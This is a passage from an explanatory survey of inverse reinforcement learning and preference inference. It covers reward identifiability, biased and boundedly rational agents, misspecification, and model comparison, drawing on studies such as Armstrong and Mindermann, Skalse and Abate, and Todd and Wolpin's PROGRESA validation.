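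These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the observer knows the temperature, and that the expert is optimal (departures from optimality add to the error). The paper therefore combines chosen experiments with a restricted reward.

### Beliefs, discounting and noise

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's beliefs, discount factor and temperature. The ambiguity grows if these are also unknown. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when the observer must infer rewards, beliefs about the dynamics and the discount factor together. For 90 states and two actions, their formula gives 16,291 unknown numbers, while the policy still supplies only 90.

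In the example, suppose the agent believes that a move succeeds with probability p. Moving is then worth d + γpg more than staying, and the observer can infer only this sum divided by τ. An agent that is sure of reaching G and values it at 2 behaves like one that believes it has a 75% chance of reaching G and values it at 2.67. It also behaves like an agent with γ = 0.6 that values G at 3. Doubling all the rewards and τ also leaves the behaviour unchanged, as in the café example.

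To separate these quantities, the observer has to fix some of them or find a situation that affects only one. Economists fix p by assuming rational expectations, while the tennis researchers fixed the reward and inferred beliefs. The discount factor γ is harder to identify, because for any value of γ some reward fits the policy perfectly. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that observers can identify it under rational expectations with certain restrictions on rewards. For instance, if the observer knows that two situations offer the same immediate rewards and differ only in what they lead to, any difference in behaviour reflects how much the agent cares about the future.

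### Predictions that survive

An observer who can't determine the reward may still be able to predict what the agent will do, if every equivalent reward gives the same prediction. Suppose someone subtracts 1 from the reward in G. The true reward falls from 2 to 1, and moving is worth 0.9. The equivalent reward falls from −3 to −4, and moving is worth 4.5 − 3.6, which is also 0.9. Now suppose someone halves the reward in G instead. The true reward again falls to 1, and moving is worth 0.9. But the equivalent reward rises from −3 to −1.5, and moving is worth 3.15. Both interventions have the same effect on the real agent, but the observer can reliably predict only the effect of the first.

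In their 2021 paper, Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which predictions survive for almost any kind of change:

| Change | Does past behaviour determine the response? |
| --- | --- |
| Adding a known amount to any reward | Yes |
| Removing an action, with the remaining dynamics unchanged | Yes |
| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Generally not |
| Giving one group the rewards of another | Only in special cases |
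| Adding a new action | Only if its rewards and dynamics combine those of existing actions in a particular way |
| Changing the dynamics or the discount factor | Generally not |

Equivalent rewards remain equivalent when a known amount is added to them, because the addition shifts them all equally. They also remain equivalent when an action is removed, because the shaping terms of the other actions don't change. If the dynamics change, the rewards may no longer be equivalent, because the shaping terms contain averages over the old dynamics.

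The observer must know the added amount in the units of the inferred reward. If a subsidy is $100, for example, the observer must also know how much $100 matters to the agent compared with the noise in its choices. Rust could make this conversion because he knew the price of an engine.

Shaping also preserves the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, because it lowers the value of every policy from state s by the same h(s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this to prove that even the reward log π gives the correct differences. An observer can therefore say how much better one plan is than another for the agent without knowing the true reward. Predicting how much an intervention would benefit the agent is harder. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that data that determine the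 behavioural response do not always determine the change in welfare.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied how American landowners chose between growing crops and using their land in other ways. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. When the researchers added land prices, as evidence of how much owners valued their fields, the data were inconsistent with this assumption. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

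When rewards that fit the same behaviour give different predictions, an observer can report the range of those predictions. For the firm's entry subsidy, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2026) first assumed only that profits are known, that staying out pays nothing, and that entry and fixed costs are not negative. Under these assumptions, the subsidy changes the share of time the firm spends in the market by between −12.35 and 0 percentage points. They next assumed that profits don't fall when demand is higher and that entry costs at least one period's profit but no more than the firm could expect to earn by staying for good. This narrowed the range to between −12.35 and −3.4 points, so the observer knows that the subsidy reduces time in the market, but not by exactly how much. These assumptions also rule out a scrap value of zero, which the firm's choices alone could not do.

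They applied the method to a study that had compared export subsidies and found that subsidies for entry costs were the least effective. The ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but still depended on the assumption that scrap values don't vary with circumstances. Without that assumption, entry subsidies could be the most effective. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) starts from the prediction instead, and examines which parameters to fix in advance so that small errors in them affect the prediction least.

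Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward which reproduces drivers' current routes need not predict their response to a toll or a road closure. This holds even though a toll adds a known cost and a closure removes an action. A flexible reward can reflect the effects of congestion, errors in the recorded routes, and roads that a driver could not use. A toll also diverts other drivers, which changes congestion and so the dynamics each driver faces. Tran and colleagues found little evidence so far from actual interventions, or from applying rewards inferred on one road network to another.

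## When the agent is not rational in the way assumed

A second environment helped the observer choose between equivalent rewards only because the observer knew how the agent planned and the agent planned the same way in both. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge probabilities, so the observer often has to infer how someone plans as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation.

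### The argument from planners and rewards

A planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so π = p(R). It contains all the agent's skills, biases and blind spots. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's whole policy. They then argue as follows:

1. Behaviour comes from a planner and a reward together.
2. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.
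3. Some absurd planner–reward pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The pair that describes the person correctly is more complex than these.

The second premise is easy to prove. One possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, so the agent's behaviour is consistent with any reward. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because this planner can reproduce whatever the agent does there too.

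In the third premise, the complexity of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Pairs that add almost nothing to the policy are therefore close to the minimum complexity. The table shows some of these pairs for someone who always has lunch at a vegetarian café.

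| Planner | Reward | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed policy | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they like least |
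| A sensible planner that treats every reward as its negative | The opposite of a sensible reward | The person hates the café but plans so perversely that they always end up there |

The last pair is about as complex as the sensible pair it reverses, though not necessarily close to the minimum. Adding the program's running time to the measure doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the fourth premise a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct description of these people would have to include such details. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so choosing one judgement adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

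The argument proves that simplicity gives little help against the absurd pairs, but not that it favours them. Even a small difference in program length can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. But the choice of programming language can determine which pair needs the extra bits, and no behaviour will ever change the ratio of the pairs' probabilities. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, makes the same point about physical theories with identical predictions. The choice between such theories hardly matters because either predicts correctly, but the choice between preferences does, since someone who wanted to help the café-goer would do opposite things under a reward and its negative.

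### What else the observer can use

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour, which the paper calls normative assumptions. An observer needs at least one such assumption, though it can be weak. Softmax choice, for example, makes better actions more likely than worse ones, which excludes the perverse planners in the table.

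Evidence from inside the agent can also help identify its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. This works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that, and establishing what a signal in a human brain represents is even harder.

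A third option is to learn the planner from data. If the observer knows what people want in some tasks, their choices in those tasks reveal how they plan, and the observer can use that planner where the rewards are unknown. The tennis researchers did the first part of this when they fixed the reward and inferred distorted beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another method, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. The first method adds the assumption that biases carry over from one task to another, and the second adds the assumption that the true planner is not too far from rational.

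### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Every assumed planner will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors an observer with unlimited data can make and still infer a reward that has the same best policies as the true one, and which still allow a reward that ranks all policies in the same order.

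| What the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |
| Softmax choice, with action values from the ordinary Bellman equation | Any choice rule that makes every action possible and the best actions most likely | A wrong temperature |
| Softmax choice, with action values from the soft Bellman equation | Some, with no simple description | A wrong temperature |

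The middle row is encouraging because an agent's lapses need not follow the softmax formula, provided that in every state it takes the best action more often than any other. But a biased person may take a worse action most of the time, and then the observer will infer that they prefer it.

Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. Skalse and Abate show that, under almost any plausible choice rule, an observer who has either of them wrong is not guaranteed to infer a reward with the right best policies. For example, suppose the agent that can stay for a reward of 1 or move to state G has γ = 0.5, and G is worth 3. Moving is worth 1.5, so it is the better choice. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9, and knows the immediate rewards for staying and moving, infers that G is worth only 1.67. With the agent's real γ, moving would then be worth 0.83, so staying would be the best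 choice under the inferred reward.

That paper counted any difference in the best policies, however small, as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way. They concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

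A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For a reward 100 steps away, an observer who assumes γ = 0.98 when the agent uses 0.99 infers a reward 2.8 times too large. Small errors in the probabilities of rare actions can also cause large errors, because softmax inference uses the logarithms of probabilities. If an agent takes some action once in 1,000 times and the observer thinks it is once in 100,000, the error in the policy is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the error in the inferred action value is 4.6τ, where τ is the softmax temperature. This error would matter if a change in the environment left the agent with only such actions.

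### Changing one's mind on the way

With exponential discounting, an agent that prefers a later reward to an earlier one keeps that preference as both come closer, but people often switch to the earlier one. Psychologists describe this with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + kt).

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, each one step after the last. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, which is better than the 0 for going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

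The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys it. If an observer assumed exponential discounting and that going home is worth 0 in either case, they could explain the naive person's choices only by supposing that the person enjoys paying for memberships.

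### A detour around the doughnut shop

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built such biases into the model class in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They jointly inferred an agent's preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting from choices such as where to eat.

A vegetarian café is worth 10 on arrival and a doughnut shop 4. The shortest route to the café takes five minutes and passes a doughnut shop after three. A longer route takes six minutes and avoids it. Another doughnut shop is two minutes away in the opposite direction. With k = 1 per minute, the café's discounted value at the start is 10/6 = 1.67 by the short route and 10/7 = 1.43 by the long one, and the nearer doughnut shop's is 4/3 = 1.33. A naive person therefore sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 4 and the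 café, two minutes further on, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so they go in.

Someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who explains every lapse as random noise will still infer the wrong preference if the lapses happen daily. If the chance of a lapse is 20%, the probability of ten in a row is about one in ten million, so the observer will soon conclude that the person prefers doughnuts.

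A sophisticated person takes the long route, because the short one would end in a doughnut worth only 4/4 = 1 from the start. But someone might also take the long route because they like the street or don't know the short one. A single walk can't separate these explanations, but two changes can:

| Why the person takes the long route | They hear that the doughnut shop on the short route is closed | Someone tells them about the short route |
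| --- | --- | --- |
| They like the street | Long route | Long route |
| They don't know the short route | Long route | Short route |
| They know they would give in | Short route | Long route |

Knowing the agent's bias is not enough to determine its reward. In the 2024 paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate consider an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how the agent discounts. They prove that if another discount function gives the next step a different weight than the agent's does, then in nearly every environment where episodes end, some rewards fit the agent's behaviour equally well but imply different behaviour under that other function.

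For example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 that can stay for 1 or move to a state worth 2 is indifferent, because moving is worth 2/2 = 1. It would also be indifferent if moving gave 2 immediately and led to a state worth −2, because 2 − 2/2 = 1. But the two rewards predict different choices if the agent becomes more patient, with γ = 0.9. Moving is then worth 1.8 under the first reward, so the agent should move, but only 0.2 under the second, so it should stay. This ambiguity matters more for a hyperbolic agent than for an exponential discounter, because the hyperbolic agent's best choice already depends on when we evaluate it.

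### Choosing which limits to infer

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework for such models. The observer fixes some of the planner's parameters in advance and infers the rest. For example, a medical researcher might fix a doctor's goals and infer how flexible or aggressive the doctor's decisions are. The paper's boundedly rational planner maximises reward minus three penalties, one each for how far the agent's decisions, its picture of the world and its belief updates are from given defaults. The weights on the penalties describe the agent's limits.

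*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models one limit in detail, a failing memory. The simulated agent starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top holds the reward. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object disappears with probability θ. The agent forms a belief from its remaining memories and acts on it as well as it can.

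With θ = 0, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, it looks several times before leaving. It has an 8% chance of remembering a single sighting for five steps, but a 22% chance of remembering at least one of three. With θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check, and with θ = 1 it guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the agent with θ = 0.7 keeps going back because it likes the room.

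The researchers inferred θ as the agent moved, by simulating many possible memories for each candidate value and giving more weight to those that predicted its actions. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.009. They also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly left agents alone if they had good memories, gave more reminders to forgetful ones, and told those with almost no memory where to go. The test was favourable because θ could take only 11 values and the observer knew the maze, the goal and the exact form of forgetting, which is unlikely to be so simple in humans.

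### How far ahead do people look?

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred a different limit, how far ahead people look, from human behaviour. In one simulated task, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in another, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. The model contains several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, between 2 and 10 for pedestrians and between 12 and 24 for drivers. A separate network sets the weight of each policy based on the current state. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's in episodes left out of the fit.

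| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited foresight (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Simple rule based on the time to a collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth of foresight vary with the state gives clearly better predictions than the other reward models. But behaviour cloning predicts better still in both tasks, and a simple rule also does better on the motorway. The inferred reward changes little. Its correlation with the reward inferred under unlimited foresight is about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method.

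The evidence that the inferred depth measures a personal trait is weaker. Pedestrians whose depth varied less tended to be more anxious (correlation −0.30, p = 0.03), but controlling for their task score weakened the correlation to −0.23 (p = 0.11). Among drivers, the change in depth near another car correlated with impulsivity at 0.42 after the same control, but this change did not reproduce well between training runs. The depth is also not a strict limit on how far ahead the person looks, since each policy uses a learned estimate of what happens beyond its last step.

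### Learning from people who are all bad at the task

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know why people fall short, only by how much. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require a declared limit εₖ for each demonstrator k and keep every reward that satisfies

best achievable total reward − demonstrator k's total reward ≤ εₖ

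for all of them. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. A reward that is the same everywhere always remains in it, so the researchers choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each of 20 demonstrators knew only one portal, so 19 of them walked past any given entrance. Because a maximum entropy method gives high rewards to common behaviour, it assigns a high reward to walking past. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under each inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

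Another experiment used the same idea with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned score was higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The declared limits take the place of the planner used in other methods. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. The researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but acknowledge that a more principled method is needed.

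### Can "rational under limits" be wrong?

An observer can explain any behaviour as rational if they may choose the agent's limits after seeing it. They could even say that a bias was the best policy in the environment where our ancestors evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this evolutionary explanation would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want what evolution favoured.

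A specific limit is easier to refute. In the T-shaped maze, an agent with no memory chooses the correct arm half the time, and any memory raises that rate. No value of θ produces an agent that usually chooses the wrong arm, so an animal that did this would contradict either the memory model or the assumed goal.

The results on foresight were a weaker test of the model. Near other cars, the model gave more weight to short foresight for pedestrians and to long foresight for drivers. Either result can seem sensible, since danger may call for a quick reaction or for careful planning. The finding would be stronger evidence for the model if the researchers had predicted the direction for each group beforehand.

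An experimenter can also change the agent's limit while leaving the reward alone. Kim, Jeong and colleagues propose time pressure, which should make the inferred foresight shorter. A reminder on the wall of the maze should stop a forgetful agent from going back to check. In both cases the observer should use the reward inferred before the change to predict the new behaviour. If the prediction works only after the observer adjusts the reward as well, the observer has probably mistaken part of the limit for something the agent wants.

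## Testing one explanation against another

A poor memory and a liking for the room may fit the original record equally well, and the reminder on the maze wall would help an observer choose between them. A useful comparison shows which explanation fits better, whether each one predicts choices that were not used to fit it, and whether the data could have distinguished the explanations at all.

### Averaging over the parameters

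Likelihood ratios, AIC and BIC judge each class by its best-fitting member. A Bayesian observer averages over all the members instead. The marginal likelihood of a class M is

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

where D is the record of choices and p(θ | M) is the prior, which describes how plausible each θ was before the observer saw any data. The Bayes factor is one class's marginal likelihood divided by the other's. An observer who thought two classes equally plausible, and then finds a Bayes factor of 3, should give the better one a probability of 75%.

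The 20 café choices, in which far trips fell from 8 in 10 to 5 in 10 on the longer map, show how much this depends on the prior. The two classes are again a walking cost of c per step and no walking cost, with τ = 0.5. Both use the same broad, flat prior on r, so its width cancels, but the prior on c doesn't cancel because only one class has a c. The table gives Bayes factors in favour of the walking cost for flat priors on c from zero to different maximums. The last column is for ten times as many choices in the same proportions.

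| Prior range of c | 20 choices | 200 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 1.8 | 5,400 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.36 | 1,100 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.09 | 270 |

With 20 choices, the observer can reverse the conclusion by changing the prior's range for c. Values of c above 1 fit these choices badly, so a prior that extends to 20 puts most of its weight on agents who would hardly ever behave like this one. With 200 choices, changing the range still changes the Bayes factor by the same proportion, but not the conclusion.

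Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, split the log marginal likelihood of a simple regression into a term that rises as the fit improves and a penalty that grows with the width of the prior. When data are plentiful, doubling the prior's standard deviation roughly halves the marginal likelihood.

Researchers often use a default prior on the size of an effect when they calculate a Bayes factor. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, tested whether foragers' leaving times became less variable with practice. The Bayes factors in favour of no change were 3.71 and 3.64 for two groups of people and 2.55 for rats. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence. A wider prior on the size of the change would have raised all three figures with the same data.

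### Predicting choices left out of the fit

Cross-validation doesn't need a prior. The observer sets aside part of the record, fits each class to the rest, and adds up the log probabilities that the fitted class gives to the choices set aside. The observer repeats this until each part of the record has been set aside once.

The marginal likelihood also scores predictions, which becomes clear when we write it one choice at a time:

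p(D | M) = p(a₁ | M) × p(a₂ | a₁, M) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, M) × …

The early factors are predictions from little or no data, so they depend heavily on the prior. Cross-validation scores only predictions made from most of the record. It therefore tests how well a fitted class predicts, while the Bayes factor tests the class and its prior together.

If we leave out each of the 20 café choices in turn and fit the other 19 by maximum likelihood, the log-probabilities of the left-out choices total −14.51 for the walking-cost class and −14.04 for free walking. Free walking predicts slightly better because its single parameter changes less when a choice is left out. With 200 choices, the totals are −121.4 and −130.5, so the walking-cost class predicts clearly better.

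The difficulty of the test also depends on which data the observer leaves out. Neighbouring decisions often resemble each other, so a class can predict a missing choice well from the choices on either side. Leaving out whole days or animals is a harder test, and leaving out a whole map is harder still. A walking-cost class fitted only to the 3-step map can't make a definite prediction for the 5-step one, since choices at one distance don't determine r and c separately.

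### Ties that no amount of data can break

Two rewards that differ only by shaping imply the same probability for every action in every state, and therefore for any record from that environment, including choices held out from fitting. If each reward in one class has such a counterpart in the other, the two classes have equal maximised likelihoods and cross-validation scores. Their AIC and BIC scores are also equal if the classes have the same number of parameters.

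The Bayes factor also equals 1 if the priors treat partners alike. Otherwise, it favours one class for a reason unrelated to behaviour. Suppose one café class fixes τ at 0.5 and another fixes it at 1, so that each agent in the second class has twice the c and twice the r − 1 of its partner in the first. If an observer gives r and c the same wide, flat priors in both classes, the values that fit occupy four times as much of the prior's area in the second class, and the Bayes factor is 4 in favour of the noisier agent. It would still be 4 after 20 million choices. A Bayes factor of 4 conventionally counts as moderate evidence, but here it comes entirely from the priors.

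### Could the comparison have found the right answer?

In model recovery, the observer simulates data from each class in turn, fits all the classes to each simulated record, and counts which one wins. The counts form a confusion table. For the cafés we can calculate it exactly, using BIC and 20 choices:

| Simulated agent | BIC selects free walking | BIC selects a walking cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
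| Walking is free, and the agent goes far 65% of the time | 95% | 5% |
| Walking costs 0.35 per step, and r is 2.39 | 58% | 42% |

With 20 choices, BIC misses the walking cost more often than it detects it, so its selection of free walking in the original data is weak evidence that walking is free. If the two agents in the table were equally plausible beforehand, that result makes free walking only 62% probable. With 200 choices, BIC would detect this walking cost about 99% of the time.

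Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, ran such a check for a task in which people see two striped patches and press a button to show which has the higher contrast. They compared three classes. In the first, people press at random. In the second, they see the contrast with some noise and sometimes press the wrong button. The third adds a bias towards one side. For each parameter setting, the researchers simulated 59 people making 300 choices each, then used BIC scores to estimate which class was most common in the group.

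| Simulated people | Class that usually won |
| --- | --- |
| Press at random | Random (probability 1.00, against 0.00 for each of the others) |
| Unbiased, with fewer than about 35% wrong presses | Unbiased |
| Unbiased, with more wrong presses than that | Random |
| Clearly biased, with few wrong presses | Biased |
| Slightly biased, with noisy vision | Unbiased |
| Biased, with more than about 35% wrong presses | Random |

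When the comparison picks the wrong class, it nearly always picks the simpler one. A win for the biased class is therefore more informative than a win for random pressing. People who see the patches well but often press the wrong button might also be classified as pressing at random.

Recovery also depends on where real people's parameters fall in the range. Ostwald and colleagues found that, among 59 real participants, BIC favoured the biased class for 30, the unbiased class for 28 and random pressing for one. At the group level, the biased class had a 0.84 probability of being the most common. But when they simulated new groups using each participant's best class and parameter estimates, the biased and unbiased classes came out about equally probable. The 0.84 is therefore weak evidence about which class is more common.

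Even a good confusion table covers only the classes that were simulated. If the real agent follows some other rule, one of those classes will still score best.

### Predicting behaviour before it happens

A stronger test is to change the agent's situation and use each explanation to predict the response before fitting it to the new data. For instance, choices on the map with the far café 7 steps away can help distinguish an impatient coffee drinker from one who dislikes walking. An observer would need about 100 choices on that map, on average, for one explanation to become 20 times as probable as the other.

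Economists have used sudden changes in policy to test one explanation against another. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes how Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise fitted models to the ages at which a firm's staff left, then predicted the effect of a retirement bonus introduced in 1982. A model of forward-looking workers predicted the effect better than a statistical model without planning. But such comparisons have given mixed results. When Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin predicted young men's later occupations, their planning model was more accurate than a statistical model for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar ones.

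Todd and Wolpin's own test used a randomised experiment. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the payments or to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about births, schooling and child labour only to data from families who had not received the payments. They then used the model to predict what families who received them would do.

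These families had never faced a school fee or a subsidy, so the researchers inferred how parents respond to money from the wages children give up by attending school. Suppose a child could earn 8,000 pesos a year and the subsidy is 2,000. The family then faces the same choice as an unsubsidised family with 2,000 more in income and a child who could earn only 6,000. In both cases, the family ends up with 2,000 pesos more than the first family's original income if the child goes to school, and 8,000 more if the child works. The researchers can therefore use differences in wages and incomes between families to estimate how parents would respond to a subsidy. This assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso, which data from unsubsidised families cannot confirm.

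The table gives attendance at ages 12 to 15 in percent, and effects in percentage points. The experimental effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin calculated each in three ways.

| | Girls | Boys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme villages before the subsidy, actual | 62.9 | 69.5 |
| Programme villages with the subsidy, actual | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| Programme villages with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9 | 77.1 |
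| Control villages in the same year, actual | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| Control villages in the same year, predicted | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Effect of the subsidy in the experiment | 7.9 to 11.5 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Effect of the subsidy in the model | 11.7 | 12.1 |

The predicted attendance with the subsidy is within one point of actual attendance for both sexes. This is partly luck, since the standard error for the sample of 223 girls alone is about 3 points. The model also predicts too little attendance in the control villages and too large an effect of the subsidy, especially for boys, and these two errors seem to offset each other. The subsidy's actual effect on boys may be unusually small in this sample, which includes only landless households. Todd and Wolpin note that it was larger, and similar to the effect on girls, when they included families with land.

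The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), also concludes that the predicted effects track the experimental ones. This agreement is good evidence that a model of parents who plan ahead can predict their response to a policy they have never seen, but weaker evidence for the model's details, because no rival model was tested on the same prediction.

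Keeping the subsidised families out of the fit also has a drawback, because an ideal Bayesian would use all the data and compare marginal likelihoods. Schorfheide and Wolpin explain that an outsider might still prefer to withhold some data, because modellers who see everything can keep revising their assumptions until the fit improves, then report a marginal likelihood as if they had started with the final version. A penalty for extra parameters does not correct for the versions they discarded. Todd and Wolpin chose the form of the parents' reward partly by how well it fitted, so the families they set aside provided a much better test than the fit did. In Schorfheide and Wolpin's simulated example, the policy maker made the smallest errors by withholding half the data and showing the modellers only the subsidised group or only the control group.

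### Does planning explain more than a habit?

To show that the agent plans, the observer must compare the planners with a model that has no goal, as well as with each other. This model could be a habit rule that repeats the last action with some fixed probability, or a switching rule that changes action after two failures. If such a rule predicts the agent's behaviour as well as the planners do, assuming optimality hasn't improved the predictions in that environment.

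Explanations can also be compared with a coin toss, which gives each of the 20 café choices a probability of one half. Its total log-likelihood is −13.86, higher than the cross-validated scores of both café classes, so 20 choices are too few to show that either class predicts better than chance. With 200 choices, the coin toss scores −138.6, lower than both classes.

Scholey and colleagues studied a richer rule in foragers who had to decide when to leave a patch of dwindling food. The optimal rule, the marginal value theorem, gives one correct leaving time for each kind of patch. The 68 people and eight rats stayed too long on average, and their leaving times typically varied by 20 to 50% of the mean. The researchers modelled the chance of leaving at each step as

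P(leave) = 1 / (1 + exp(b + w rₙ))

where rₙ is the current reward, w is the weight the forager gives it, and b is a constant bias. Foragers who follow this rule need not plan ahead or compute any future value. The best version let w depend on how rich the environment was, and it reproduced both the average leaving times and their spread. It also accounted for an odd result in the rats, whose leaving times varied more in rich environments even though they left sooner there.

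This doesn't show that foragers ignore the future, because the optimal rule had no noise and so could not have matched variable behaviour, just as a strict mileage threshold could not match Zurcher's decisions. A fairer test would give a planning forager softmax noise too, but Scholey and colleagues compared versions of their own rule with one another. Their check of model recovery, which used 100 simulated foragers per version, also covered only those versions.

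Habit rules predict best when nothing changes. Behaviour cloning, for instance, predicted people's road crossing better than any inferred reward did. After a change, a habit rule is often of little use. A rule that Mexican parents would carry on as before would have predicted 62.9% attendance for girls under the subsidy, 11.5 points too low. An observer should therefore compare planners with habits both on held-out choices and in a new environment, since the better predictor may differ between the two.

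### Could any reward explain the choices?

Revealed-preference tests check whether any reward could make the agent's choices optimal. They come from the study of shoppers, where the observer knows the prices and what each shopper buys. Suppose that on Monday a coffee costs $1 and a cake $2, and a customer spends $5 on one coffee and two cakes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the customer spends $5 on two coffees and one cake.

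| | Monday's prices | Tuesday's prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coffee and two cakes (bought on Monday) | $5 | $4 |
| Two coffees and one cake (bought on Tuesday) | $4 | $5 |

On Monday the customer could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $1 left for more coffee. If more is always better, Monday's basket must be worth strictly more to them than Tuesday's. On Tuesday they could have bought Monday's basket and also had $1 left, so Tuesday's basket must be worth strictly more than Monday's. No reward function can satisfy both conditions.

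Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, covers any number of choices. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, states it for price lists αₖ and baskets βₖ. Some reward that increases with every good explains all the choices if and only if there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that

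φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ) for every pair of choices k and s

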